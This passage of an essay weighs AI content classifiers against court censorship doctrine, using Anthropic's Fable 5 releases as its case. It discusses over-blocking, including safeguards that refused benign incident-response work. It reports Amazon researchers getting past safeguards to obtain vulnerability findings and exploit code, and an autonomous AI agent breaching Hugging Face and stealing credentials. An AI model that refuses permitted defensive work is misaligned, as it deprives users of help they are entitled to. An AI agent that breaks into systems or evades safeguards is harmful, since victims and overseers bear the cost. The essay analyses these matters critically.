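- The court has to decide promptly.

Brennan thought that a person whose job is to censor would care less about free expression than a judge would. He also noticed that a distributor who could show a film in most other states might not think one state worth a lawsuit. Chatbot users are in a similar position. A block takes effect at once and lasts until the user acts, and most people find it easier to try another chatbot than to argue.

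### Fable 5's first five months

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it chose to over-block. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic called this fallback a far better experience than a refusal, which is fair as long as the older model can handle the request.

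Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes fallbacks that stopped real misuse, so it is an upper bound on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The average also doesn't show the effect on biologists. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

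The company argues that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back from everybody for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Compared with that, biologists lost little, since they could still use Opus, and everyone else gained a better model. This argument is strong if the restriction is brief, but it gets weaker the longer biologists have to work with an older model than their colleagues in other fields.

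Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Under the cost rule, this miss added almost no harm. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others can check.

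Nevertheless, it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The model came back on 1 July, but the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so resolving the dispute burdened programmers who had nothing to do with it.

The episode also shows why a detector's mistakes can affect a company differently from everybody else. Anthropic's best model was off the market for nearly three weeks after a miss that gave attackers little or nothing new, whereas the company loses some goodwill and perhaps a subscription when it wrongly blocks a programmer. A company that has been through this will tend to block more than the rule recommends, because it has to fear a regulator's reaction to a miss as well as the harm itself.

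Anthropic then loosened the restrictions by introducing a new biology classifier on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, and it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reached Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did not.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic said it had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It also allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was the main thing the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. It did not allow them to write exploits for those vulnerabilities.

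Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models says that Fable still blocks vulnerability searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders tend to have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The form of the file is therefore a rough clue to who is asking, and unlike a typed claim of authority, it is a feature of the material being searched. But anyone can download open-source code, and some honest researchers have only the compiled program.

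Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept this approach. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable keeps strong safeguards in both fields, and the company had recently expanded its verification programmes. Professional biologists in particular still avoid over-blocking mainly by proving who they are.

### What the 85% and the 60% count

Both percentages are hard to interpret, because Anthropic has described each of them in two ways.

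The 85% referred to all biology-related fallbacks in August, but to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. Suppose that out of 100 fallbacks, 80 came from elementary questions and 20 from professional research. If the new classifier removes 85% of the elementary ones and none of the others, 32 remain, so the total falls by only 68%.

The 60% appears both as a cut in false positives and as a cut in average interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says part of the improvement came from allowing vulnerability searches. If those searches had caused 40 of every 100 interventions, allowing them would have removed all 40 without making the classifier better at telling attackers from defenders. The classifier would then have needed to intervene in only 20 fewer of the remaining 60 cases, or a third, to reach the advertised 60%.

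Users, such as a security engineer who can now search her own code, benefit whether the gains came from a better detector or a looser policy. But the cause matters for predicting further progress, because once a company has relaxed an overly broad policy, the hard cases remain.

The August post also doesn't report how many harmful biology requests the new classifier misses, only that Anthropic verified that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the earlier burden on biologists contributed to safety. The company published more on cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in one of its tests.

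In another comparison in the system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. This fits the cost rule, since a harmful request that the detector misses can do more damage with a stronger model.

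### The investigation that the safeguards stopped

Shortly after the model's return in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block, until the company can better control access |
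| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Blocking somebody who is responding to a break-in is therefore an error by the company's own standard. In late August Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, complained that such errors were taking up time defenders couldn't spare, and called the delay a "safety penalty". Its main example was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Talos, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate an attack on the company, and switching to another model slowed the response.

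Talos was retelling a case that the victim had already described. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken in through a malicious dataset and stolen credentials. To reconstruct the attack, the company wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

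Hugging Face's original account supports Talos on the main point but is milder in other ways. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, and reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, whereas Talos concludes that defenders should control their own safeguards.

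Hugging Face did not name any provider, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company's team had tried Claude Opus and Fable. If so, the safeguards blocked work that Anthropic lists as benign, and falling back from Fable to Opus would not have helped, because Opus requests were blocked too. The investigator was handling the same commands as the attacker, but was only reading a record of what the attacker had already run.

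Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack. That's sensible, but it makes the defender pay for the detector's mistake. A hospital with two IT people doesn't have the machines or staff that Hugging Face has to run a large model at short notice. Other defenders go without newer models. A security professional quoted by SC Media still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

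### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

AI companies shouldn't simply copy the courts, because a refusal isn't a punishment. A user whose chatbot won't write an exploit doesn't go to prison and can look for help elsewhere. The difference is a little smaller in Speiser's case, because he lost only a tax exemption. The Supreme Court thought that withholding a benefit because of what somebody said would deter speech much as a fine would. But California was penalising people for what they advocated, while a company that declines to write an exploit is usually indifferent to the user's opinions.

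A company also differs from the state in that its customers can leave. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. When over-blocking drives customers away, the company bears some of the cost in lost business. But competition doesn't protect the victims of harms the detector misses, who are often not customers, so a company that responded only to competition would probably block too little.

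A company's decisions are harder to separate from the state's when officials pressure the company. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. The parallel with the export controls on Fable 5 is only partial, because those controls concerned security, not offensive books. But a company that wants its model back on sale has as little reason to fight for a programmer with a harmless question as a distributor has to fight for any particular reader.

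The most important difference is that some harms can't be undone. American law generally lets people speak and punishes them afterwards if they break the law. This works well enough for a libel or a threat, but a trial can't reverse the release of a dangerous virus. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to develop a biological weapon. When the possible harm is that large, a threshold far below 0.1% can be reasonable.

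The value of c_m should depend on how much harm a particular answer could enable. If every answer were assigned the full harm of a pandemic, c_m would be large enough to seem to justify blocking anything. For example, if a miss were a billion times worse than a wrongful block, a one-in-a-billion chance of harm would be enough to block help with a pupil's biology homework. Explaining a blood test gives nobody a new way to make a virus, so its c_m is close to zero however terrible pandemics are. Help with designing the shell of a virus has a higher c_m. Gene therapies use such shells to deliver treatments, but Anthropic worries that the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

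Anthropic's best reply is that skilled attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a company may not know which answers are dangerous. That supports a wide safety margin around virology, but it's a poor reason to withhold an explanation of someone's cholesterol results. Anthropic has mostly stopped withholding such explanations since August.

### The same lyrics, labelled rap

Courts aren't a perfect standard either, because people with plenty of context can misread it. Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich tested this in *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music* (2016). They gave people identical violent lyrics and told some that the song was rap and others that it was country. Those told it was rap found the lyrics more offensive, more literal and more in need of regulation. In another experiment, the researchers also varied what readers learned about the songwriter's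 race. That made no detectable difference, but the genre label still did.

The participants weren't jurors, and no opposing lawyer reminded them that singers make things up. But prosecutors use rap lyrics as evidence, and Anthony Elonis wrote some of his Facebook posts in the style of rap. If jurors treat rap lyrics as confessions but country lyrics as fiction, knowing the genre makes their judgement worse.

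A company that gives its detector more facts about a user runs the same risk. A user's nationality, employer or taste in music might help the detector interpret a request, or might only bias it. Researchers could test this by keeping the request fixed and changing one irrelevant fact at a time, as Dunbar and his colleagues did.

The legal system can at least respond to such findings. In 2022 California passed a law that requires judges, before they admit creative work as evidence, to consider research on whether that kind of work introduces racial bias. A defendant's lawyer can raise the point in open court, but someone whose request a detector blocked often can't tell which fact counted against them.

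### Giving reasons and hearing appeals

Explaining a decision creates a risk that courts seldom face, because the person who receives the explanation can immediately try again. One of Anthropic's tests of its safeguards uses an automated attacker that may call the protected model up to 400 times. The attacker learns when the system has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An honest researcher would use the same information to rephrase a harmless question.

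Anthropic faced this trade-off when it launched Fable 5. Besides the visible fallbacks, the model had safeguards against some work on developing advanced language models, and Anthropic did not tell users when these were triggered. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon apologised, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the safeguards visible.

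Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this explanation on his blog. Anthropic also warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

Even so, the apology seems right. Somebody who gets a deliberately weakened answer without being told may build on it, or waste a day looking for a mistake of their own. They also can't complain about a decision they don't know about. Visible errors are easier to live with and correct, even if there are a few more of them. Anthropic said that flagged requests sent through its programming interface would also return a reason. If that reason named only a broad category, such as cybersecurity, honest users would learn what went wrong without attackers learning the exact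 words to avoid.

Paul Chambers waited two and a half years for a court to clear his name, but a chatbot company could handle an appeal in seconds by having a stronger model reread the blocked conversation. That model may repeat the mistake if it sees only the same text, so the user needs a chance to add context, such as the purpose of the work or proof of permission. Attackers would also use appeals, but a company could limit how often each account can appeal. An appeal that took days would be useless during an incident like Hugging Face's.

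The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain why they removed a user's post and to handle complaints without leaving the decision entirely to software. Lawmakers wrote those duties for posts people publish, not for answers a chatbot declines to write.

So far, companies have put more formal effort into hearing about the harmful uses their detectors miss than about the harmless ones they flag. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report ways past its cybersecurity safeguards, and said it was creating a team to monitor the most important reporting channels day and night. In the same announcement, it promised further refinement for programmers whose harmless code the new classifier would flag.
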